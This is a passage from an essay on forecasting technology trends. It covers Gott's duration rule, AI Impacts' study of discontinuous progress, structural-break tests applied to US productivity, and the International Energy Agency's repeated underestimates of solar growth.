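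Gott also cites successful tests of the rule's 95% range, which runs from 1/39 of the time something has already lasted to 39 times that long. The range correctly predicted how much longer about 95% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day of the 1993 paper would last. Ord shows that such estimates have the right success rate for *any* pattern of lifetimes, provided that the observations come at random moments. By Gott's own calculation, the range is correct for 96% of the people alive in 1993, yet the same rule gives a 60-year-old a 50% chance of reaching 120. The tests therefore can't show that the rule gives good odds for a trend of a particular age.

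In practice Caves and Gott disagree less than the bet suggests. Caves accepts the rule as the best available guess when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and Gott accepts that records of similar cases allow narrower predictions.

Technology forecasters can nearly always identify a relevant time scale, such as the four to five years it takes to build a chip factory. The rule does particularly badly with very young trends. It gives a one-month-old trend a 50% chance of ending within a month, even if the budget behind it is fixed for the year. Davidson makes a similar criticism of Laplace's rule in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, where he recommends setting the initial chance of an event from comparable cases or common sense.

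### Trends that attract attention

Forecasters rarely come across trends at random moments. Gott would not use his rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Monton and Kierland, 2006) defends the weaker claim that age is often some evidence of remaining life, and explains the problem with an example of tourists at a geyser. If their bus arrives for the start of an eruption and leaves after ten minutes, they will always have seen ten minutes of it, however long it lasts. If they instead happen to drive past an eruption that is ten minutes old, its age is some evidence that eruptions are short, because most moments in a long eruption come later.

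The argument that assumes we observe a trend at a random moment in its life often doesn't apply to technology trends. If analysts start writing about a trend once it has five years of data, its age at that point depends on when they chose to write about it. That age rules out lifetimes shorter than five years, but it gives no reason to favour a total of ten years over fifty.

People also notice trends because they are unusually long or steep. Suppose 1,000 measures each have a 20% chance of a turning point every year. After twenty years, about 12 of them will have had none, and books about exponential growth will use these as examples. Gott's rule gives each of them a 91% chance of lasting two more years, but the true chance is 64%, the same as it was at the start. A trend's age is evidence that it will last only to the extent that some trends are more durable than others. Farmer and Lafond's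 finding that longer records improve cost forecasts suggests that many technologies have stable growth rates, but their dataset leaves out most of the failures.

The essay *Generalizing from One Trend* gives examples of people extending striking trends too far, including a 1999 book, published shortly before the dot-com crash, that predicted the Dow Jones index would soon reach 36,000. These examples were chosen because the trends ended, so they have the opposite bias to Alexander's. A commenter on the essay recommends checking how long other trends have lasted and whether any physical limits apply, which would be a better guide than either list.

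### Adding what is known about limits

Gott's predictions for Bill Clinton show how much such knowledge can help. Clinton had been US president for 127 days when the 1993 paper came out. From that figure alone, the 95% range for his remaining time in office was 3 to 4,953 days. Using term limits, election dates and the records of earlier presidents, Gott narrowed the range to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days later. The extra information ruled out a very late departure and made an early one less likely, because presidents rarely leave in the middle of a term.

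A trend is more likely to continue for the next few years than its age alone suggests if the technology is known to be far from its limits and the relevant factories are already paid for and under construction. Once the trend gets close to a limit, its age hardly helps predict how much longer it will last.

When the timing of a limit is uncertain, a forecaster can combine evidence about the limit with the trend's age. Suppose an eight-year-old trend has a 40% chance of running out of funding within five years, and Gott's rule, used to cover all other risks, gives it a 62% chance of lasting that long. If the two risks are independent, the trend has a 0.6 × 0.62, or 37%, chance of lasting five more years. This works only if the trend has never come close to the financial limit before. If it has always been close to that limit, its survival so far already reflects the funding risk, and multiplying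 would count that risk twice.

Alexander's default rule gives the AI trend a 50% chance of lasting until 2033, seven years from now. If AI investment doubled every year until then, it would take up about half of world output. The chance of the trend continuing at its present pace until 2033 should therefore be well below 50%, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth or better algorithms replace much of the extra spending. Financial limits matter less over two years, and existing construction plans make a sudden stop in that time less likely than the rule implies. Those plans are weaker evidence against a change of pace, which can happen without a matching change in compute.

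## How often progress jumps above its trend

A single very large advance can make a forecast wrong, even if growth then returns to its old rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) is the main attempt to count such jumps. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI might improve abruptly, so they looked for abrupt improvements in other technologies.

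### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly, searched for historical data on related measures, and compared each new data point with the trend before it. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it counts as a 95-year jump.

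For a measure that grows exponentially at a continuous rate g, and rises from v₀ to v₁ over Δt years, the formula is

jump = ln(v₁/v₀)/g − Δt.

A big advance after a long lull may not count as a jump, because the years it took are subtracted from the years of progress it represents. In 2026 physicists in Houston raised the highest temperature at which a material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) at normal pressure from 133 to 151 kelvin (James 2026, *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record*). At the average rate of progress from 1911 to 1993, a gain of 18 kelvin would take about 11 years. This one took 33, so it was not a jump.

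AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. A jump is robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with a well-established trend. Without the robustness test, the method would count noise as jumps. For example, book production in western Europe was 180 years ahead of its trend after the invention of the printing press. AI Impacts does not count this jump as robust because the data points are 50 or 100 years apart and some earlier centuries show jumps nearly as big.

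The researchers also had to fit a curve to the earlier trend. They chose between a straight line and an exponential by eye, and rarely tried anything else. By these rules, the size of the Royal Navy's biggest warships jumped above its trend 19 times between 1637 and 1876, on two measures of size. There are no jumps if the trend is a hyperbolic curve instead. About a fifth of the substantial jumps in the study therefore depend on which curve the researchers fitted to one navy's ships.

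### What AI Impacts found

| | All substantial jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Separate events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

Katja Grace, the study's first-named author, summarised it in a blog post. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end, and the percentages in the post fit 38. These are the ten events behind the large, robust jumps:

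| Year | Event | Measure | Jump (years, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | 8,500 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 230 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 350 |
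| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | 6,800 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

The years in the last column depend as much on how slow the earlier progress was as on how big the advance was. The pyramid was about five times as tall as anything before it and the 1919 aeroplane about four times as fast as the best liner, yet the pyramid's jump counts as 24 times as many years, because buildings had hardly grown for thousands of years. In 1957, pellets launched into space raised the altitude record more than 600-fold, but this counts as only 35 years, because rockets had already been raising the record so quickly.

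### Two jumps, and a famous drug that made none

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as one unit of its weight. It was roughly 0.5 for gunpowder in about the year 800 and 1.85 for the best chemical explosive of 1942, which is growth of 0.11% a year, or one doubling every 600 years or so. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. This rise of about 2,400-fold, or eleven doublings, would have taken some 6,800 years at the old rate. If the earlier trend is treated as linear instead of exponential, the rise would have taken almost four million years. The exact figure means little, but the jump is large on any reasonable curve.

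Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that explosives could not have improved gradually from chemical to nuclear, because nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones and there is nothing in between.

The first nuclear weapons do not appear to have made explosive power suddenly cheaper. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. The same explosive power from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development costs. The comparison is rough, and it favors TNT, because the TNT figure covers only the explosive.

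AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* treats the record temperature as rising in a straight line from 1911 to 1986, by 0.41 kelvin a year, to reach 35 kelvin. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it to 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took one, so it counts as a jump of 140 years. The record also rose much faster afterwards, so 1987 was a turning point in the trend too. Later that year another material added 12 kelvin, which would have been 29 years of progress at the old rate. It counts as only ten because the average rate since 1911 now included the earlier jump.

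AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds no substantial jump in progress at reducing US syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, even though penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s and US cases fell by about 80% in fifteen years. The largest departure from the trend equaled five years of progress at the previous rate. It came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. As late as June 1942, the United States had made only enough to treat ten patients.

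The older treatment for syphilis, arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of those who completed it, no worse than penicillin's early results. But it took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full course. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished. The share of all patients cured may therefore have risen about fourfold in a few years. AI Impacts could not find the data to measure this. It suspects the jump would not be large anyway, because the arsenic drugs had been an enormous improvement on mercury thirty years earlier.

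### Why 12 in 38 is not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust jump. Forecasters can't use that share as the probability that a given technology will have one, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped. It asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and offered rewards, which Discover reported as $50 to $500 for a strong historical example. AI Impacts says its cases are probably heavily skewed towards large jumps and describes its figures as a loose upper bound.

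Of the 38 measures on AI Impacts' list, 12 had a large, robust jump. How much this overstates the rate among measures in general depends on how much more likely a jump made a measure to reach the list. If measures with such a jump were three times as likely to be listed as measures without one, the general rate would be about 13%. If they were ten times as likely, it would be about 4%. Nobody knows the right multiple. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps outside that period.

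The frequency of jumps also depends on whether one counts trends or subject areas. The pyramid accounts for three of the 14 large, robust jumps because AI Impacts tracked structure height in several ways. Nine of the 21 subject areas, or 43%, had such a jump.

Despite the bias, the search convinced Grace that jumps are more common than they had seemed, though still not that common. At first, many suggested examples turned out to be gradual, which Grace took as a sign that jumps were very rare. The researchers later found a good number of jumps in places where they had not particularly expected any.

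### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

Nuño Sempere, who had investigated ship sizes independently of AI Impacts, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies, from nuclear weapons to roller coasters and portable gas stoves, from a Wikipedia list. The list's editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. Sempere briefly read about each technology and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had jumps that looked big. Guessing that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, Sempere estimated that roughly 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump.

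This sample is less biased, but the judgements are much more subjective, since Sempere could record a jump without a measure or any data. The petroleum industry is on the list of big jumps because it began growing rapidly around 1850, but a new fuel can spread very quickly without making heat or transport suddenly cheaper. Aviation is listed because of the Wright brothers, but powered flight had no earlier trend to compare their work with. Critics also questioned the inclusion of the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, because computing power per dollar improved at about the same rate before and after its invention in 1959.

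Grace's experience is another reason to be cautious about judging from short histories. When AI Impacts collected data on inventions reputed to be revolutionary, many turned out not to have made a clear jump. Penicillin and Eli Whitney's cotton gin are two examples. The best estimate for the cotton gin is a jump of 10 to 25 years, but the trend it is measured against is very unreliable.

An AI Impacts researcher also objected that an entry such as "robotics" covers dozens of measures, so the chance that at least one of them jumped is much higher than the chance for any single measure. Sempere checked this by splitting the list into broad and narrow technologies, and found big jumps in 24% of each group. But only five broad technologies and seven narrow ones had big jumps, which is too few to settle the matter.

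Sempere objected that AI Impacts' robustness test excludes real jumps that are poorly recorded, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. This is probably true of some early inventions. It matters less for a forecaster who has decades of good data on a modern measure and wants to know how often progress jumps above such a trend.

### From a count to a yearly chance

A forecaster usually needs the chance of a jump in the next few years, not at some point in a technology's history. Dividing the number of jumps by the number of years observed gives a yearly rate, but the result for several trends depends on whether the forecaster averages their rates or pools their years. Suppose one trend has a single jump in 100 years of data and another has none in 3,000. Averaging their yearly rates of 1% and zero gives 0.5%, while pooling the years gives one jump in 3,100, or about 0.03%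 a year.

AI Impacts reports both kinds of figure. The table compares them with one of Sempere's and one calculated from AI Impacts' records of the fastest passenger crossings of the Atlantic, which show six substantial jumps between 1841 and 2020.

| Reference class | Jumps counted | Chance per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of all 38 trends, pooled | Substantial | 0.02% | 0.2% |
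| Average of the trends' own rates | Large and robust | 0.1% | 1% |
| Only trends that had such a jump | Large and robust | 0.2% | 2% |
| Sempere's technologies with a big jump, since 1750 or their invention | Big | 1% | 10% |
| Atlantic passenger speed, 1841–2020 | Substantial | 3.4% | 29% |

The highest rate is 170 times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from counting jumps of different sizes, but that can't explain why the easiest standard to meet has the lowest rate. The pooled figure is low because it includes thousands of years for which there are almost no data. The rates in the bottom three rows are too high to apply to an ordinary trend, because somebody chose those cases knowing they had jumped.

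The rate of jumps also depends on the period used. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of any size happened by 1960. The other two were the superconductors of 1987 and the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper finished in 2009. A forecaster who thinks the last sixty years are the best guide would use a rate less than a third of that for the previous sixty.

If nothing else is known about a well-measured trend, a sensible starting estimate for the chance of a large, robust jump is about 1% per decade, though selection probably makes even that too high. This is compatible with Sempere's 24%, because a 24% chance of a big jump over 150 years works out to less than 2% per decade.

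Jumps occur in a small share of years but account for a much larger share of progress. On average, large, robust jumps contributed 14% of the total gain in AI Impacts' trends. A forecast that assumes the trend will continue without a jump will therefore be right about jumps in nearly every year, but it will occasionally miss a century's worth of progress at the trend's past rate.

### Do jumps happen where few people are trying?

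AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare on "natural and desirable metrics". One explanation is competition. If many companies are trying to make a product cheaper, one of them will use each small improvement as soon as it becomes possible, so few large ones will be left to find. If hardly anyone cares about a measure, a big improvement can be feasible for decades before somebody makes it.

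The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, believed a ship that large would be worth building. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for four decades. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, fired a small shell and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Artillery designers could perhaps have reached the altitude of its shells earlier, but they had little reason to try.

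AI Impacts' categories give similar evidence. Sixteen of the trends track a feature of a product that is not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The six trends that came closest to tracking a product's main purpose had two jumps in total, neither of them large. However, about half of all 88 jumps come from ship sizes and building heights, so the difference partly reflects those two subjects. Grace lists the effect of effort as a question for future work, and nobody has yet tested it with a direct measure of effort.

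Records for the fastest Atlantic crossing allow a comparison between periods of more and less competition. From the mid-nineteenth century, passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest crossing. Between 1841 and 1909 they raised the record in many small steps, and the biggest jump equaled ten years of progress at the previous rate. Aircraft later set records less often, and there seemed to be less interest in this particular record, but they made four jumps of 19 to 25 years. AI Impacts calls this weak support for the idea that competition makes large jumps less likely. The support does seem weak, since the technology changed at the same time as the level of interest.

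### Jumps despite heavy competition

Several of the largest jumps came from intense effort. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries, but spending on them had probably never been near that level, and the physics that made the bomb possible was only a few years old. Even when competition has used up the improvements people already know how to make, a new discovery or an unprecedented budget can still produce a jump.

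The 1919 flight is harder to dismiss, because the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize and several teams were racing to win it. The jump happened because aeroplanes had to pass a threshold in range. They had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this could not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then reflected years of gradual improvement all at once. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had that range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

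The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest earlier aircraft in the record had managed 288. Any such missile was bound to set a record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds separately could have predicted this. Forecasters can apply this lesson by watching technologies that are still useless for the task but improving faster than the current leader.

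Superconductivity fits the competition explanation least well, because physicists had been raising the record temperature for 75 years and still missed an improvement of 58 kelvin. A well-regarded theory implied a limit of about 30 kelvin, which may have discouraged them from searching further. If so, many competing researchers can miss a large improvement when they all share the same mistaken belief.

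In a heavily funded field, then, the measures that customers pay for should improve mostly in small steps. Jumps are more likely in secondary measures, after sudden increases in funding, and where a rival technology is close to a threshold. AI is heavily funded, and AI Impacts found no substantial jump in either of its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. The chess result is fairly good evidence because it covers 1984 to 2018 and the ratings were never far from their trend. The image-recognition result is weaker evidence because that trend had only two years of earlier data.

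Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in AI, because the trends are so steep. The compute used to train the largest language models grows about fivefold a year, so a developer who suddenly spent enough to use ten times as much as anyone else would be less than a year and a half ahead of the trend. A ten-year jump would take nearly ten million times as much. So the absence of ten-year jumps should not much reassure someone worried about sudden change. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so even a one-year jump would suddenly make it ten times as long, and AI Impacts' method would not count it.

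## Telling a turning point from the ordinary course of a trend

A turning point at first leaves the level almost where it was, unlike a jump, which can show up in a single data point. Forecasters therefore have to judge whether a turning point has happened while the evidence is still thin. They can raise a false alarm by announcing one when growth is only fluctuating around its old rate, or miss one and keep forecasting with the old rate after it has changed.

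The more readily forecasters announce turning points, the fewer real changes they miss and the more false alarms they raise. Those who announce one after every unusual year catch real changes early but are usually wrong. Statistical tests let forecasters choose how to balance the two errors, but only more or better data reduces both at once.

### Why steady growth feels like a turning point

If a measure doubles every three years, its gain over the last three years equals its level at the start of that period. At any point in steady exponential growth, people can therefore say truthfully that recent progress matches all earlier progress put together, even though this seems to describe a special moment.

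A steady trend can also look like a turning point when it crosses a threshold. Suppose solar electricity gets 10% cheaper every year and the local alternative costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. When solar costs 5.5 cents, few people buy it. A year later it costs 4.95 cents and sales surge, although its price has fallen at the usual rate.

People also tend to notice growth late. Imagine a town with 100,000 cars, ten of them electric, where the number of electric cars doubles every year. After five years there are 320, and most residents have never noticed one. After another five there are about 10,000, or one in ten. Residents remember a sudden change in the second five years, but the growth rate was the same in both periods.

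Random fluctuations also produce false slowdowns. Farmer and Lafond estimated that solar module prices fall by an average of 10% a year, with yearly shocks of 15%. At those values, the price rises in about one year in four even when the underlying rate has not changed, and about one time in six it is higher after two years than at the start. Treating each rise as the end of the trend would produce two or three false alarms a decade on average.

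### Testing for a change at a known date

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for whether a relationship changed at a particular date. The forecaster fits one model to the whole record, then fits the same model separately to the data before and after the date. Two separate fits always match the data at least as well as one, so the forecaster checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

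For a simple growth rate, with fluctuations of a known size, this amounts to comparing two averages:

z = (g₂ − g₁) / (s·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here g₁ and g₂ are the average growth rates before and after the date, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of years in each period, and s is the standard deviation of yearly growth. If the underlying growth rate has not changed, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time.

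Suppose growth averaged 3% for 25 years and 1.5% for the next five, and s is 1.5 percentage points. The denominator is 1.5 × √(1/25 + 1/5), or 0.73, so z is about −2.0. Even after five years of growth at half the earlier rate, the evidence only just passes the usual standard for statistical significance.

The 5% false alarm rate holds only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Economists who test for a change in 1973 usually choose that year because they know growth slowed around then, which makes the test likely to find a slowdown.

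### Searching for the date

If the date of the turning point is unknown, a forecaster can run the test at every possible date and keep the strongest result, but this makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the increase is smaller in practice, but still large.

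In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how strong the best result from a search for a turning point must be. If the search tests for a change in a single growth rate and covers the middle 70% of the record, the largest squared z must exceed 8.7 for a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance. The search leaves out the first and last 15% because averages over a few data points are too erratic.

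This table applies both standards to the example above, with 25 years of data before the change. It shows roughly how many years after the change a forecaster has an even chance of detecting it.

| Change in growth rate | Date known | Date unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 1 year | 4 years |
| 1.5 points | 5 years | 13 years |
| 1 point | 13 years | 89 years |
| 0.75 points | 40 years | never |

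A change of 0.75 percentage points in the growth rate would never be detected, however long the new rate lasts, because 25 years of fluctuating data do not measure the old rate precisely enough. Yet over forty years such a change alters the level by about a third.

Even Andrews's higher standard can be too low for short records. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested for a break in a forecasting model of US output fitted to quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, just above Andrews's 1% threshold of 26.7, but when Hansen simulated data of the same length with no break, statistics that large came up 10.6% of the time. The date of the break was also uncertain. The best estimate was late 1980, with a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982 by one method and 1981 to 2011 by another.

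In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, their method finds the dates that fit the data best, then tests whether allowing one more break improves the fit by more than chance would. The test guards against adding a bend to the curve for every fluctuation.

### Changes that have only just happened

These searches exclude the most recent changes, which forecasters care about most. With forty years of data, leaving out the last 15% excludes six years. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated searches that run closer to the end of the record. When they left out only 5% at each end, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 1% gave false alarms 2.3% of the time.

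In 2003, Andrews proposed a different test for a change at the end of a record. It compares how badly the old model fits the latest few years with how badly it fits each earlier stretch of the same length. If hardly any earlier stretch fitted as badly, something has probably changed. The change could be in the size of the fluctuations rather than the growth rate, so van Norden first adjusted the data for a fall in volatility in the 1980s.

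Van Norden then simulated how quickly this test would detect faster growth in Canadian output per worker, which had been growing by 1.4% a year. If growth doubled, the test had an even chance of detecting the change within about six quarters. If growth rose by half, it took about five years to have the same chance. These delays are shorter than most in the table because Canadian growth had become fairly steady, and because the simulated forecaster always tested for a change at the right date.

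A forecaster who repeats an ordinary 5% test every year as new data arrive will eventually get a false alarm. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues (2005), in *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models*, distinguish testing a finished record from monitoring, in which a forecaster starts with a period known to be stable and checks whether each new observation is consistent with it. Monitoring methods raise the threshold to limit the total risk of a false alarm, so they take longer to detect a real change.

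### US productivity after 1973 and 1995

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is the best-studied example of how long it takes to recognise a change in trend. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) estimate in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* that productivity grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5% in the 1970s, and nearly 3% again from the late 1990s. Yearly fluctuations were about as large as these changes in the underlying rate.

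Edge and colleagues collected the long-run growth estimates that official bodies published at the time. At the start of 1970, the president's Council of Economic Advisers put long-run growth at 2.8% a year. It lowered this estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Economists took about five years to recognize the full size of the slowdown.

They recognised the acceleration of the 1990s just as slowly. Historians of the period usually date it to about 1995, but these were the estimates early in each year, in percent:

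| Source of estimate | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

All three were lower in 1997 than in 1995 or unchanged, two years into the acceleration. This was reasonable given the published data, but the data were wrong. In January 1997, the official figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7%, and two years later it had been revised to 2.5%. Part of the revision came from a change in how statisticians measured output, which raised growth rates for many past years.

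The forecasters behaved as if they were following a simple rule. Each year they compared the latest growth figure with their existing estimate and moved the estimate by about a ninth of the difference:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate).

If growth changes permanently, this rule takes nearly six years to close half of the gap between its estimate and the new rate, and almost 30% of the gap remains after ten. Edge and colleagues also tried a larger fraction, 0.219, which speeds this up. In the 1970s this version responded much faster, and its estimate fell from 2.8% to 1.3% between January 1974 and January 1975. But it had already given a false alarm, falling to 1.9% in 1971, before the slowdown, and returning to 2.8% two years later.

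Formal tests confirmed the 1990s acceleration only several years after it began. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, illustrated the new tests with data on US manufacturers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, and found a break in the mid-1990s that would arise by chance in fewer than two records in a thousand. Van Norden recalculated the odds with simulations that allowed for a search so close to the end of the data and got about one in a hundred, which is still strong evidence.

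The 1973 slowdown is less clear in formal tests than in most histories. *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth* (Jimeno, Moral and Saiz, 2006) dates two breaks in output per hour for the whole US economy, around 1973 and in 1996–97, but two of its three basic tests could not reject the hypothesis of no break. The paper cites Hansen for both dates, but van Norden, who reran the analysis, reports that Hansen found no break in the early 1970s. Van Norden's account is probably more reliable. A result for durable goods alone also would not settle what happened in the rest of the economy.

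Later data have made the 1990s look less like a turning point. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, estimated growth in total factor productivity using data on the whole US economy from 1964 to 2014. It found a single break, in the early 1970s, when growth halved from about 0.6% to 0.3% a quarter. On this account, the faster growth of the late 1990s raised the level of productivity but did not lastingly change its growth rate. The paper also mentions updates of another model in which the US economy returned to slow growth in 2005. If that is right, the professional forecasters raised their estimate to its peak of 2.6% about a year before the fast growth ended.

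The Australian paper also concludes that households and firms took up to three decades to adjust to the 1970s slowdown. This conflicts with the published estimates, which had come down by 1979. Those estimates are direct evidence of what economists believed, whereas the paper infers beliefs from spending and investment with a model that could be wrong. The same model is the basis for the paper's estimate that output per person would have been about 45% higher by the mid-2010s without the slowdown.

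### What a positive test is worth

Even a good test gives misleading results if turning points are rare. Suppose a measure has a 5% chance of a turning point in any year. A test detects 80% of real turning points, which statisticians call a power of 80%, and raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In a thousand years of such data, the results would be:

| | Turning point | No turning point | Total |
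|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Negative test | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 positive results, only 40 are real, so a positive result has about a 30% chance of being right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(real | positive) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.30.

The result is still informative, because it raises the probability sixfold. A negative result lowers it from 5% to about 1%.

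The 5% starting figure is plausible for US productivity. The usual account puts changes in the trend around 1973, 1995 and 2005, and three changes in about 75 years of good data is 4% a year. The 80% detection rate is much too generous for a change that has only just happened. If the test detects only 20% of turning points in their first year, the thousand years yield 10 real alarms and 95 false ones, so a positive result has less than a 10% chance of being right.

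Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than raising the power. A positive result is right 68% of the time with 80% power and false alarms in 2% of quiet years, but only 34% of the time with perfect power and false alarms in 10% of quiet years. A stricter threshold also reduces power, so a forecaster cannot get the first combination simply by demanding stronger evidence from the same data.

A second positive test would raise the chance of a turning point from 30% to 77% if it were independent of the first. Another test on the same series a year later would not be independent, because it would reuse nearly all the same data. Evidence about causes, such as a halt in the growth of research budgets, is better because it comes from separate data.

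Revisions can overturn even a confident result. Van Norden describes a model that economists James Kahn and Robert Rich built to judge whether US productivity was in a fast or a slow growth phase. In September 2006, the model's estimated probability that growth had been in the slow phase in the first quarter of that year was well under 10%. By December 2008, the estimate for the same quarter was over 95%, and fifteen months later it was below 60%. For Canada, van Norden found strong evidence of a break in early 1999, but that evidence disappeared in May 2002 when statisticians revised the output figures.

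If there is a 30% chance that a trend has reached a turning point, preparing for the change is worthwhile when missing a real turning point would do more than about 2.3 times as much harm as responding to a false one. Those harms differ between a central bank and a solar manufacturer, so the two can reasonably make different decisions from the same evidence.

### Forecasting after a suspected change

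A forecaster who is sure that growth changed five years ago can still do better by ignoring the change and averaging over a longer period. Suppose yearly shocks to growth have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of the last five years then has a standard error of 4.5 points. A thirty-year average has a standard error of only 1.8 points, but it is biased towards the old rate because 25 of those years came before the change. If the true change was 2 points, the bias is 1.7 points, and the typical error from both sources is about 2.5 points.

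The two methods are equally accurate when the change is about 5 points. For larger changes, including the old data makes the forecast worse. In lectures, Hansen cites work by Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showing that the best period to use generally includes everything after the break and some of the data before it. Hansen still recommends using only the later data, because more complicated rules improved forecasts little in simulations, and adds that there is no good theory of how to forecast after breaks. Using only the later data is sensible once ten or fifteen years have passed since the break. With only a few years of new data, it is safer to use a rate between the old one and the new one.

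### Solar power: a slowdown forecast every year

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has repeatedly expected growth in solar installations to stop. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that in the agency's main 2018 scenario, annual additions of solar capacity worldwide would decline to 90 gigawatts by 2035. The world added about 100 gigawatts in 2018 and, by the agency's own estimate, close to 600 gigawatts in 2025.

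The agency repeated this mistake for years. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reproduces a graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's successive scenarios with actual installations. Each new scenario starts from the latest, higher level of installations and then stays roughly flat. The agency corrected the level every year but not the growth rate, so each new scenario put the same turning point a year later.

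Other scenarios also fell short. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a study of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which found that even the scenarios most favourable to renewable energy greatly underestimated solar growth. The article also reports that the outlooks projected total energy demand well. Total demand changes slowly, so assuming modest growth works. But solar additions grew by nearly 30% a year from 2018 to 2025, and at that rate a forecast of flat additions is 40% too low after two years and more than 70% too low after five.

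The agency says its long-term scenarios show where existing or announced policies would lead and are not predictions. That is a fair defence of a single scenario, since governments later adopted stronger policies. But governments had done so for many years running, and a forecaster could have treated that as part of the trend. The agency's shorter-term forecasts, which are predictions, had a similar problem. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports that the agency's May 2021 forecast of wind and solar growth for that year was nearly 40% higher than its forecast from a year earlier, when it expected the pandemic to do more damage.

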